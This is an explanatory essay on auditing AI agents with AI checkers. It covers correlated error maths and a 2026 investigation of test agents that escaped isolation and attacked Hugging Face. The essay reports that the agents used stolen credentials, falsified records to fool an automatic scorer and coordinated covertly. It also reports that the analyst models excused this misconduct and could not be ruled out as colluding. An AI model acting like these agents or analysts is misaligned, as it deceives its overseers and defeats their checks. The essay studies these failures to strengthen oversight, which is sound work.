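Suppose two archives differ only in one transcript, where the agent used its own key in one archive and a stolen key in the other. If the first model misses the stolen key, it writes the same report on both archives. A reviewer who sees only that report must then reach the same verdict on both, however capable the reviewer is.

Such a reviewer can still find faults inside the report, such as a conclusion that the quoted evidence doesn't support. It can also check the totals. If the report accounts for 9,400 transcripts and the archive holds 10,000, the other 600 need an explanation.

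The first checker can leave a problem out of its report even after finding it. Anthropic's automated agent, for example, identified sabotage but left it out of its overall reports on two models. A second checker that read only those reports would have had no reason to object. The second checker therefore needs the transcripts, or at least a random sample of those the first one passed.

### The effect of shared errors

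Two models may well miss a breach for the same reason, such as a stolen key in an unusual format. If their miss rates are *m*₁ and *m*₂, then

chance that both miss = *m*₁*m*₂ + *r*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

where *r* is the error correlation, the degree to which the two fail on the same cases. The product *m*₁*m*₂ is the chance that both would miss if their errors were unrelated, and the rest is the addition due to shared errors. The formula is the ordinary definition of correlation, rearranged, so it holds for any two checkers. (A yes-or-no event with probability *m* has variance *m*(1 − *m*), which is where the square root comes from.)

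If each checker misses 20% of problems, the chance that both miss the same problem is 0.04 + 0.16*r*. The same formula works for false alarms if the auditor uses the false alarm rates instead. The table assumes the same *r* for both kinds of error, although in practice *r* could differ between them.

| *r* | Missed, if either can flag | False alarms, if either can flag | Missed, if both must agree | False alarms, if both must agree |
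|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 956 | 72 | 25 |
| 0.3 | 18 | 816 | 62 | 164 |
| 0.6 | 27 | 676 | 53 | 304 |
| 1 | 40 | 490 | 40 | 490 |

As *r* rises, both arrangements become more like a single checker. At *r* = 0.6, the second model misses 27 of the 40 breaches that the first model missed, or 68%. It still misses 20% of all breaches, but the auditor needed it only for those 40.

Shared errors matter even more when the checkers are good. If two checkers each miss 1% of breaches and their errors are unrelated, both miss about 1 breach in 10,000. If their errors are modestly correlated (*r* = 0.3), both miss about 1 in 330. An auditor who simply multiplies the two miss rates could therefore underestimate how often both checkers fail by a factor of thirty.

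A second checker can also add nothing when *r* is only moderate, because the correlation can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. If the first checker misses 20% of breaches and the second misses 50%, an *r* of 0.5 means that the second catches none of the breaches the first missed. The auditor should work out the joint miss rate before deciding whether *r* is low enough.

### A precedent from software engineering

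Engineers faced this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. The expected gain in reliability depended on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

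Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and 23 were correct more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs.

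The shared faults included subtle mistakes in geometry. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, for example, more than one programmer tested for only one of the two possible angles. The researchers did not think the specification caused the shared faults. One explanation they suggested was that some parts of any problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

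Two checkers' misses can be correlated even if the checkers have nothing in common, because some breaches are harder to catch than others. Suppose half the breaches in an archive are easy and both checkers always catch them, while each checker misses 40% of the hard ones, independently of the other. Each then misses 20% of all breaches, but both miss the same 8%, rather than the 4% expected if their misses were uncorrelated, which gives *r* = 0.25.

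*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers, using models from several companies, and obtained 48 acceptable programs in three languages. On 429 inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Programs written by different companies' agents in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to compute the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

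Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs and a majority vote of three failed on 131, though the worst trio failed on 419. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and accounted for more than half of all single-program failures. An auditor can similarly expect extra checkers to give good protection against one that is unusually bad, but much less against a mistake that most of them make.

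### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Three frequently relevant studies found that AI models' errors overlap, but each measured something other than the *r* in the formula.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models on multiple-choice questions. Its measure, CAPA, is how much two models agree beyond the chance agreement expected from their accuracy, as a share of the maximum possible excess. It uses the probability each model gives to every option, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. More accurate models were more alike, even when they came from different developers. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Using an auditor model from another company may therefore not remove this bias. But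 CAPA does not measure the correlation between two models' misses, and answering multiple-choice questions is not much like searching a log.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions, and measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard the figure was 60%, against 33% for random choices among the wrong answers, and on another it was 42% against 13%. These figures can't give us *r* because they cover only cases where both models are wrong, and *r* depends on how often that happens. With a yes-or-no verdict such as "breach" or "no breach", there is only one wrong answer, so two mistaken checkers would always agree.

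The highest figure comes from a forecasting study, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), in which the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Spiro had three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

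The 0.77 correlation is weaker evidence of shared blind spots than it appears, because both models' errors are measured against the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters make unrelated guesses scattered around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, about events that happen half the time. Their errors would still have a correlation of about 0.86. A missed breach is a different kind of error, so 0.77 doesn't belong in the formula for an audit.

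Some newer studies did correlate whether verdicts were right or wrong. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models chose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on one dataset, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, which decided whether one sentence followed from another. A common way to express this is the number of independent voters that would be equally informative:

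effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. However, the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and people disagreed on many of the items, so some of the models' "errors" may have been defensible readings.

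*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) is the closest match to an audit. Zhou and Lin planted errors in true statements by changing a number or a name, and counted only misses, meaning altered statements that a model accepted as true. Among three fairly small open models, the average correlation between misses was 0.40 for altered numbers and 0.37 for altered names. All three models missed the same altered number about 3 times as often as they would have if their misses were independent, and the same altered name about 18 times as often.

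None of these studies tested auditor models on long transcripts, so an auditor has to measure *r* for her own checkers. Until she has, 0.4 to 0.6 is a reasonable range to plan with. In the running example, that range would leave 21 to 27 breaches undetected, compared with 8 if *r* were 0.

### Choosing a checker that fails differently

A less accurate second checker can catch more breaches than a more accurate one if it fails on different cases. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones, which were right about 66% of the time. If an auditor treats these error rates as miss rates, two leading models would both miss about 4.8% of breaches, while a leading model and a small one would both miss about 3.6%. But a model that is wrong a third of the time might also flag a third of the harmless transcripts, so pairing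 with a small model makes sense only if the auditor can dismiss false alarms with little effort.

Giving the checkers better evidence may help more than changing the models. When Zhou and Lin gave the same three models a trusted reference for each statement, there were no longer any cases in which all three missed an error. For the credential rule, the equivalent reference is the list of credentials issued for each run. Two models that have to guess whether a key looks legitimate will tend to guess alike, and being able to look it up leaves them less to guess about. This only works if the list is right, because an error in it would mislead both models.

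### When one checker influences another

The formula treats the two miss rates as fixed, but checkers can change each other's verdicts. Suppose the second model sees the first one's verdicts before reading the transcripts, and accepts half of the "no breach" verdicts without a proper check. Of the 40 breaches that the first model missed, the second now misses 20 by deferring and 4 of the other 20 through its own errors, for a total of 24 instead of 8, even though both models are as capable as before.

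The system under audit can influence the auditor too. Krishnan tested this in Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* with 150 invented cases about procurement, exceptions to access rules, and what a model's documentation should disclose. In each case, an AI system had made a decision with some supporting evidence, but not enough to meet the policy. An auditor model gave a private first verdict. In most versions of the test, the audited system could then reply before the auditor gave its final verdict.

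In 12% of cases the auditor first judged the decision suspicious or non-compliant, received no new evidence, and then passed it, sometimes with caveats. Reminding the auditor to stay independent and rely on evidence reduced the rate to 4%. When the other system had no chance to reply, the auditor wrongly passed none of 25 cases. If the true rate were 12%, zero in 25 would still occur about 4% of the time, so the comparison is suggestive but rests on few cases. The cases were borderline by design, and the rate would probably be lower for clear breaches.

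The auditor often saw the gap in the evidence at once and later reduced it to a caveat, so most of the errors were not failures to notice. One of METR's analysis agents similarly played down a correct concern. Krishnan suggests a rule to prevent this. If the auditor first finds that a requirement is unsupported, its final verdict can't be "compliant" unless new evidence satisfies the requirement or the auditor explicitly drops it and explains why. He concedes that the rule is very strict, since a better explanation of the same facts can sometimes justify changing a verdict. A milder version is to record the first verdict before any reply arrives and send every reversal to a person.

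### When everyone leaves the check to someone else

Adding checkers can also make each of them do less, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in teams of AI agents. A single agent, or a manager agent with eight coders running on the same model, had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

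The teams gave up more performance than the single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for two other models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gaps ranged from 3 to 17 points, and Mythos Preview had the smallest.

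To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task, but the difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for these behaviours. This supports diffusion of responsibility as the main cause. However, the model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its labels, though it had to support them with quotations. The same behaviours also explained the gap much less well on the news task.

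The failed remedies matter most for someone designing an audit. The researchers gave each coder a reviewer, had the coders review one another, and had the manager review everything. They also tried telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Neither these reviews nor a group chat reliably closed the gap. The teams did best when one agent was the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the single agent's level. On the news task, it came close for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points short.

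These teams were building software, not auditing it, and all the agents were Claude models. Still, an audit that divides transcripts among several checkers has the same weakness, because each checker can finish its share without anyone examining a key that passes between shares. One checker, or one person, should be responsible for the whole claim and able to reopen any verdict.

Carelessness can cancel the benefit of a second checker. Suppose two reviewers each relax because the other is there, and their miss rates rise from 20% to 40%. At *r* = 0.4, they would both miss about 51 of the 200 breaches, more than the 40 that one careful reviewer would miss alone.

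### Combining many findings into one conclusion

An audit of a whole model may rest on dozens of findings, which someone has to combine into a single judgement. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that this step can go badly wrong even if every finding is sound. Their UK AISI paper, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, concerns plans to have AI agents research the safety of their successors. Its example is ten papers that each give evidence that a new model isn't scheming. Treating these ten as independent makes scheming look very unlikely, but the real probability is much higher if they all rely on the same unproven theory of how models behave.

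Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is scheming, and it then passes ten tests. A safe model always passes each test, and a scheming one passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.01%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the theory behind all ten tests is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass every one. The chance of scheming is then about 2.2%, about 200 times higher. An eleventh test based on the same theory would hardly change it, but a single test that didn't depend on the theory could halve it.

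Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of such overlap. AI agents may share weights and training data, human reviewers may share biases, and studies may share methods and assumptions. They add that several findings can depend on one another as a group even when no two of them are correlated, so checking them in pairs can miss the dependence. To avoid this problem, an agent could choose a few key findings to combine, but the conclusion would then depend on that choice.

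The argument is conceptual, and the paper doesn't measure how often assessments fail in this way. But it suggests that an auditor can, with little effort, list beside each finding the model, the data and the main assumption it depends on, then work out what would remain of the conclusion if each of these proved wrong. The paper also suggests a more formal method, Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of which uncertain claims depend on which others.

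### Estimating the error correlation from a labelled sample

To estimate *r* for two checkers, the auditor runs both on the same transcripts, all of which she knows to contain a breach. These can be the planted problems she used to measure the miss rates, together with real breaches that people found without either checker's help. Neither checker should see the other's verdicts. She then counts the four possible outcomes. With 100 breaches, the result might be:

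| | Second checker catches it | Second checker misses it |
|---|---|---|
| First checker catches it | 72 | 8 |
| First checker misses it | 8 | 12 |

Each checker missed 20 of the 100, and both missed 12. Unrelated errors would have produced about 4 joint misses. Solving the formula for *r* gives

*r* = (joint miss rate − *m*₁*m*₂) ÷ √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

which is (0.12 − 0.04) ÷ 0.16, or 0.5. In an archive with 200 similar breaches, she should expect both checkers to miss about 24.

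A hundred breaches give only a rough estimate of *r*. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.7, and narrowing it to ±0.1 would take about 470 breaches. If the checkers rarely miss anything, she will need many more, because *r* depends on the few breaches that at least one of them missed.

To check whether the overlap is just luck, she can use a method from Zhou and Lin. She keeps each checker's number of misses the same but randomly shuffles which breaches it missed, a few thousand times. If the shuffled results almost never contain as many joint misses as the real data, the errors are related. With the counts above, 12 or more joint misses would hardly ever occur by chance.

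She needs a separate estimate for false alarms, from transcripts that people have judged harmless. She should work out *r* for each kind of breach where she has enough examples, because an average over easy and hard breaches applies only to an archive with the same mixture. With three or more checkers, she should count how often all of them miss, because the correlations between pairs don't determine how often that happens. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation could fall even as the majority's decisions became less reliable.

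Agreement on unlabelled transcripts can't replace the labelled sample, because it gives a reliable estimate of the total number of breaches only if the checkers' errors are unrelated. The estimate is the product of the numbers of breaches that the two checkers found, divided by the number that both found. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. In the running example, each model finds 160 of the 200 breaches. If their errors are unrelated, both find 128, and the estimate is 160 × 160 ÷ 128 = 200, which is correct. But at *r* = 0.6 both find 147, and the estimate falls to 174. Since the two models have found 173 different breaches between them, the auditor would conclude that about one was still undetected, when there would be 27.

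## An investigation that relied on AI analysts: the Hugging Face incident of 2026

METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of a real audit in which AI models did most of the reading. The investigators published both their findings about the attack and an account of how their analysis agents had failed.

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well two of its models could hack. About 1,200 agents that the company meant to keep apart found a way to leave each other messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done and why.

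### The terms

OpenAI asked for the review and set its scope. METR agreed to answer seven questions, mostly about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration between 26 June and 13 July. OpenAI added one of the seven, about whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from those days. The review did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry, its planned fixes, or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's systems.

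METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free model access from OpenAI. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and it sent comments on structure, emphasis and tone. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. According to METR, the public report discloses any removal that was important to the conclusions.

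METR also admits that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. This worry affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its substantive claims. Independence rules for assessors exist to limit such pressures, but here readers can rely only on METR's disclosure.

### How the set of transcripts grew

The investigators originally planned to spend two days on site. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On a second visit, the investigators tested how much was missing. They drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board and had an analysis agent search the transcripts for the author of each. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the analysis agent found the authors of only three.

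OpenAI later searched more carefully and found six authors, so the analysis agent had missed at least half of those it could have found. Six cases are too few to give a useful miss rate. OpenAI also repeated the test on roughly 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. Both results suggested that most of the relevant activity was missing from the transcripts.

OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, which it found with a simple text search for agents that had used the board. Allowing for overlap, the investigators then had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

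The larger set changed the account of what had happened. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, says the team learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified some of their records and that one agent had coordinated much of the cheating. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, dates the discovery of the falsified records to the second-to-last day. The agents already had a way to generate the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face to make the results look honestly earned, not to steal answers as Cotra had first assumed.

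If the investigation had ended after two days, it would have missed much of this. At the time, METR warned in its first draft that it could not draw confident conclusions because it did not know how complete the data was. Having more analysis agents reread the first 280 transcripts would not have made up for the ones that OpenAI had not yet supplied.

### How the analysis agents worked

The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and often managed sub-agents, which managed sub-agents of their own. Much of the work consisted of twelve sweeps. In each, the model read every transcript in pieces, looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people. It listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another analysis agent read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, looked up some of the surrounding context, and wrote a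 report. The investigators read reports and a selection of excerpts.

A person at the end of this chain could reject a weak finding but was unlikely to notice an event that the sweep had not listed. The investigators also read some randomly chosen passages themselves.

The investigators could not query the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. They therefore could not change one detail of the scenario and run it again, as Google DeepMind's researchers did with Gemini, and had to infer the agents' motives from the records.

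### What the analysis agents got wrong

Some of the errors were factual, like the data missing from a draft figure. One analysis agent reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. Another searched all the transcripts for anything interesting and found some real conflicts between agents, but many of its claims did not hold up when checked. The model that sorted messages by project could not reliably distinguish attempts to falsify records from attempts to trick the scorer directly, so METR merged the two categories.

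Greenblatt, who half-jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation", says the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident, missing key details or very hard to understand.

More subtly, GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In the clearest example, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit the malicious code change described earlier, labelling it as temporary network diagnostics. One analysis agent played this down, and a second suggested that even the first account might have overstated the concern.

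The second analyst's reason was that the agent had approval from "the board" and, as far as the agent knew, might have had the repository owner's approval too. The board was the message board where the attackers were coordinating. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, compares this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because the other robbers approved the job.

Both analysts ran on the same model and made the same kind of error, so the second opinion made the account less accurate. Highly correlated errors can have this effect. The investigators could correct the account because the main facts were simple (the credentials were stolen and the label was false). This would have been harder if the episode's meaning had depended on hundreds of earlier messages.

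METR saw no sign that either analyst was lying. It suspects that the same tendency made other summaries too charitable about deception, and that the summaries may also have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. The deception may therefore have been worse than METR reports and the teamwork less impressive, so readers can't correct for the bias by assuming that everything was more serious than reported.

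### Why spot checks were hard

A spot check works well when a person can compare a claim with a short passage, but here the passages were also hard to understand. Agents wrote to each other in compressed strings of abbreviations, and their reasoning made little sense without the surrounding context. The investigators at first thought a word in the messages referred to a project phase, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

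The analysis agents also produced well over 1,000 pages of reports, which often did not highlight the most important findings. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 33 hours to read 1,000 pages of 500 words each, without checking any of them against the transcripts. The investigators had no time to read much of the analysis from three of the twelve sweeps.

The investigators also wrote parts of the report away from OpenAI's premises, where they could not reopen the transcripts. One anecdote describes an agent that other agents pressed to sacrifice its own task for the group. The analysis agent's account leaves unclear whether it had confirmed that the agent did so. METR says in a footnote that the investigators could no longer check when they added the anecdote.

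An auditor can avoid some of this by requiring a transcript and step reference for every finding, and by copying the surrounding passage into the audit file while she still has access. The investigators asked for evidence they could check and adjusted their instructions as they went, with somewhat better results.

### Whether the analysts were honest

GPT-5.6 Sol was itself under investigation. It accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR says it had cooperated extensively with other agents in activity it knew to be unwanted. The analysis agents were separate copies of the same model with different instructions, but METR could not rule out that they lied or deliberately left things out. METR also worried that reading transcripts full of agents helping one another might make an analysis agent more likely to collude with them.

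METR noticed no lies from the AI analysts, but is not confident that it would have detected them. Greenblatt says that the team had no strong reason to expect the analysts to sabotage the investigation. However, the team also had no test that would have exposed a dishonest analyst.

A model from another developer could have reread a sample of the transcripts. That would have reduced the risk of copies of one model covering for each other, but not the risk of errors that different companies' models share. It would also have needed OpenAI's cooperation, because OpenAI controlled the data and the free access covered only its own models.

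### Falsified records

Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests. The agents seem to have been trying to mislead the automatic scorer rather than people, but the false entries ended up in the records the investigators used as evidence.

METR counts at least 96 such transcripts. The sweep that produced this count missed some falsification that the investigators already knew about, and more skilful falsification would have been harder to detect. An earlier sweep for deception had missed the practice entirely. The investigators found it while following up that sweep's results, and only then designed a sweep to look for it.

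This supports Sloan's point in *Digital pantograph* that a model asked to read documents answers the questions it was given, whereas a person who reads them also comes away with new questions. The contrast is slightly overstated, since the investigators found their new question by examining AI output. But people had to decide that the question deserved its own sweep.

OpenAI's report says that none of the observed attempts to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. METR, however, found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use logs other than the transcripts METR received, or if OpenAI did not observe the cases METR found. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so METR's report does not address the difference. An auditor comparing such statements should ask which logs each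 one refers to.

The message archive raises a similar concern. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. METR saw agents try to delete messages and fail, and thinks it unlikely that any of them altered the archive. But METR had no transcripts from 19 July, when agents had access that would have made altering the archive easier.

### What the investigators validated

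Despite these problems, METR thought it could not have done the work without AI in the time it had. It believes a human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors.

The investigators also validated some of the steps that their other findings depended on. With the larger set of transcripts, they repeated the completeness test on 100 new random messages. An analysis agent found the exact action that wrote 93 of them. METR believes it identified the source of six more, leaving one untraced. (The published breakdown adds up to 101, so METR probably counted one message twice. The slip is harmless, and readers can spot it because METR listed the categories.)

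METR concludes that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. One failure in a sample of 100 gives a 95% upper bound of about 4.7% on the missing share, so the sample supports "over 95%" but not "well over". Many transcripts also lacked some of the agent's activity, and METR estimates that it covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

The investigators also validated their estimates of when each action happened. The transcripts did not show these times, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had looked up the time. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from their neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test gave little evidence of how accurate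 the method is over long stretches without any.

As an outside check, OpenAI looked up the exact times of 20 actions. For ten of them, an agent had seen the time, and METR's figures were right to within seconds. The other ten times were estimates, which were right to within a few minutes. Because only ten estimates were checked, up to 26% of such estimates could still have larger errors. The method is therefore good enough to establish the order of the main events, but not to determine which of two agents acted first when they acted a minute apart.

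Albergotti presents the investigation as a real-world test of using AI to counter AI, and says that the AI fell short. That is fair if the aim was to have AI replace human investigators. But the analysis agents also helped three people reconstruct what more than a thousand agents had done in under a week on site, and this reconstruction corrected the investigators' initial beliefs about the motive. Greenblatt claims more broadly that incidents are becoming harder to understand faster than AI is getting better at helping. He was well placed to form this impression, but a single investigation can't establish a trend.

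### Counts and judgements

METR had already found a similar pattern in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. As METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises it, when progress was easy to verify, agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they were significantly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or modelling an adversary.

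The analysis agents were most dependable on tasks of the first kind, such as building the method for estimating times. They did badly when they had to decide what an act meant or which finding mattered. METR made both assessments, so they are not fully independent, and neither measured how often analysis agents misjudge a transcript. Still, the distinction helps show which of the investigation's conclusions deserve the most confidence.

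| Conclusion | Basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agents sent over 70,000 messages and files | Pattern-matching on the archive | Analysis agents wrote the details of most patterns |
| The transcripts cover nearly all the agents that posted | Tracing 100 random messages | Small sample, traced by an analysis agent |
| At least 96 transcripts contain falsified entries | An AI sweep with follow-up | The sweep missed known cases |
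| About 700 agents joined the attack | An AI sweep | The total depends on how the model judged participation |
| Of 100 agents that joined at the peak, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it | AI labels for the agents' reasoning | METR had no time to inspect the labels in detail |
| Agents only rarely tried to deceive people | AI sweeps and summaries | METR gives no miss rate |

Someone with access to the data could recount the messages, look up each traced message and read the 96 transcripts. The figure of 97 is a count of a model's interpretations, so a different set of instructions could change it, even though it looks just as exact. Stricter criteria did change another figure, the share of agents interested in falsifying their records. Earlier estimates with looser criteria had put it at around 50%, while one later sweep found that at least 20% were clearly interested.

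A conclusion based on AI reading can still be sound if it would hold even if the AI had missed most cases. One sweep for agents that considered alerting people to the misconduct returned ten hits, of which three to six were genuine. Even if the sweep caught only one case in ten, the true number would be 30 to 60 out of about 1,300 agents, or less than 5%, so METR can safely say that agents very rarely considered it. METR also reports that none of the agents in these examples went on to alert anyone. Showing that none of the 1,300 did would take a much better sweep, because a single missed case would make that claim false.

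## Where the chain of checkers can end

METR's investigators had no test that would have exposed a dishonest AI analyst, and a second analyst of the same kind would have raised the same doubt. According to the regress of oversight, every audit is in this position. Written out as an argument, it has four premises:

1. A checker's verdict gives assurance only if someone has good grounds for relying on the checker.
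2. Those grounds can come only from another checker whose own verdict gives assurance.
3. Checkers cannot supply one another's grounds in a circle.
4. Nobody has an infinite number of checkers.

If all four are true, no verdict ever gives assurance. Anyone who thinks that some audits do give it has to reject a premise.

Plato rejected premise 1 in the fourth century BC. *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz 2007), a Nobel lecture in economics, recalls a character in the *Republic* who finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Auditor models make too many errors for that answer to apply to them. Two more promising answers reject premise 2, because an auditor can also gain confidence in a checker by reading it, if it is simple enough, or by counting its mistakes. A third rejects premise 3 and has the checkers check one another. A fourth arranges overseers in a ladder, each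 checking a slightly stronger system. It rejects premise 2 only for the lowest overseer, which people must be able to trust without relying on the ladder.

The argument also treats assurance as all or nothing. Confidence comes in degrees, so an auditor could stop when another layer would not reduce doubt enough to be worth adding. To judge this, though, she needs to know how much doubt there is, so she still needs a standard to measure it against.

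### A checker simpler than the thing it checks

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's model, Claude. The proof is written in the programming language Lean and has 17 million lines, far too many for a person to read. The next day, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, certified that the proof was correct.

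They could do this because Lean divides the work between two programs. A large program translates what a person or an AI has written into a minimal logical language (Xataka, *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*). A small program, the kernel, then checks every step of the translation. *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian's (2026) notes from an MIT lecture, describes this as a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms. Nobody has to trust Claude, Alpöge or the large program, because a mistake by any of them would leave a step that the kernel rejects. One independently written checker checked the whole proof in 28 minutes.

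A kernel is software too, and Lean has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that programmers have written kernels in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. But in Knight and Leveson's experiment, programmers who worked separately still made the same mistakes, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on this argument.

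Formal proofs and tests give better evidence that a checker is reliable. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of the checkers that accepted the proof come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website, tests dozens of checkers on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Lean's official kernel judges all of them correctly, while a few of the other checkers accept at least one invalid proof.

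This still requires some trust, because the formal proofs about the two checkers assume set theory, and someone had to check those proofs too. But the remaining assumptions are few and much easier to examine than 17 million lines, and mathematicians already relied on most of them.

The kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches what people meant, so it would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Lean's Comparator tool deals with part of this problem. Someone other than the prover writes a file containing the statement with a placeholder instead of a proof, along with a list of the axioms the prover may use. The tool then checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement from those axioms.

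People still have to judge the statement itself. This was fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis. According to the joint certification, reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), the statement was part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted it. It fits on one line, and Alpöge did not write it. This has been harder for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about them in September 2026, and it passed Lean's checks. But mathematicians disagree about whether it answers the original question, according to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*.

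Some rules for computer systems can take this form. Lean's website describes how Amazon's cloud business, AWS, verified properties of Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access what. Researchers in France have used formal verification to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits, as Mehta notes in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. In both cases, the rules had exact terms and the check was on a program.

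The credential rule comes close. Suppose the company's login system automatically records which key opened which system during which run. A few lines of code can compare every entry with the list of issued keys, so the auditor needs no model. She still has to trust that the login records and the list are complete, and that "opened a system with an unlisted key" is what the policy meant by using a credential. If she has only the transcripts, the code depends on a model's labels, as temporal-logic monitors do. A company that wants auditable agents can therefore gain more from keeping better login records than from buying a second auditor model.

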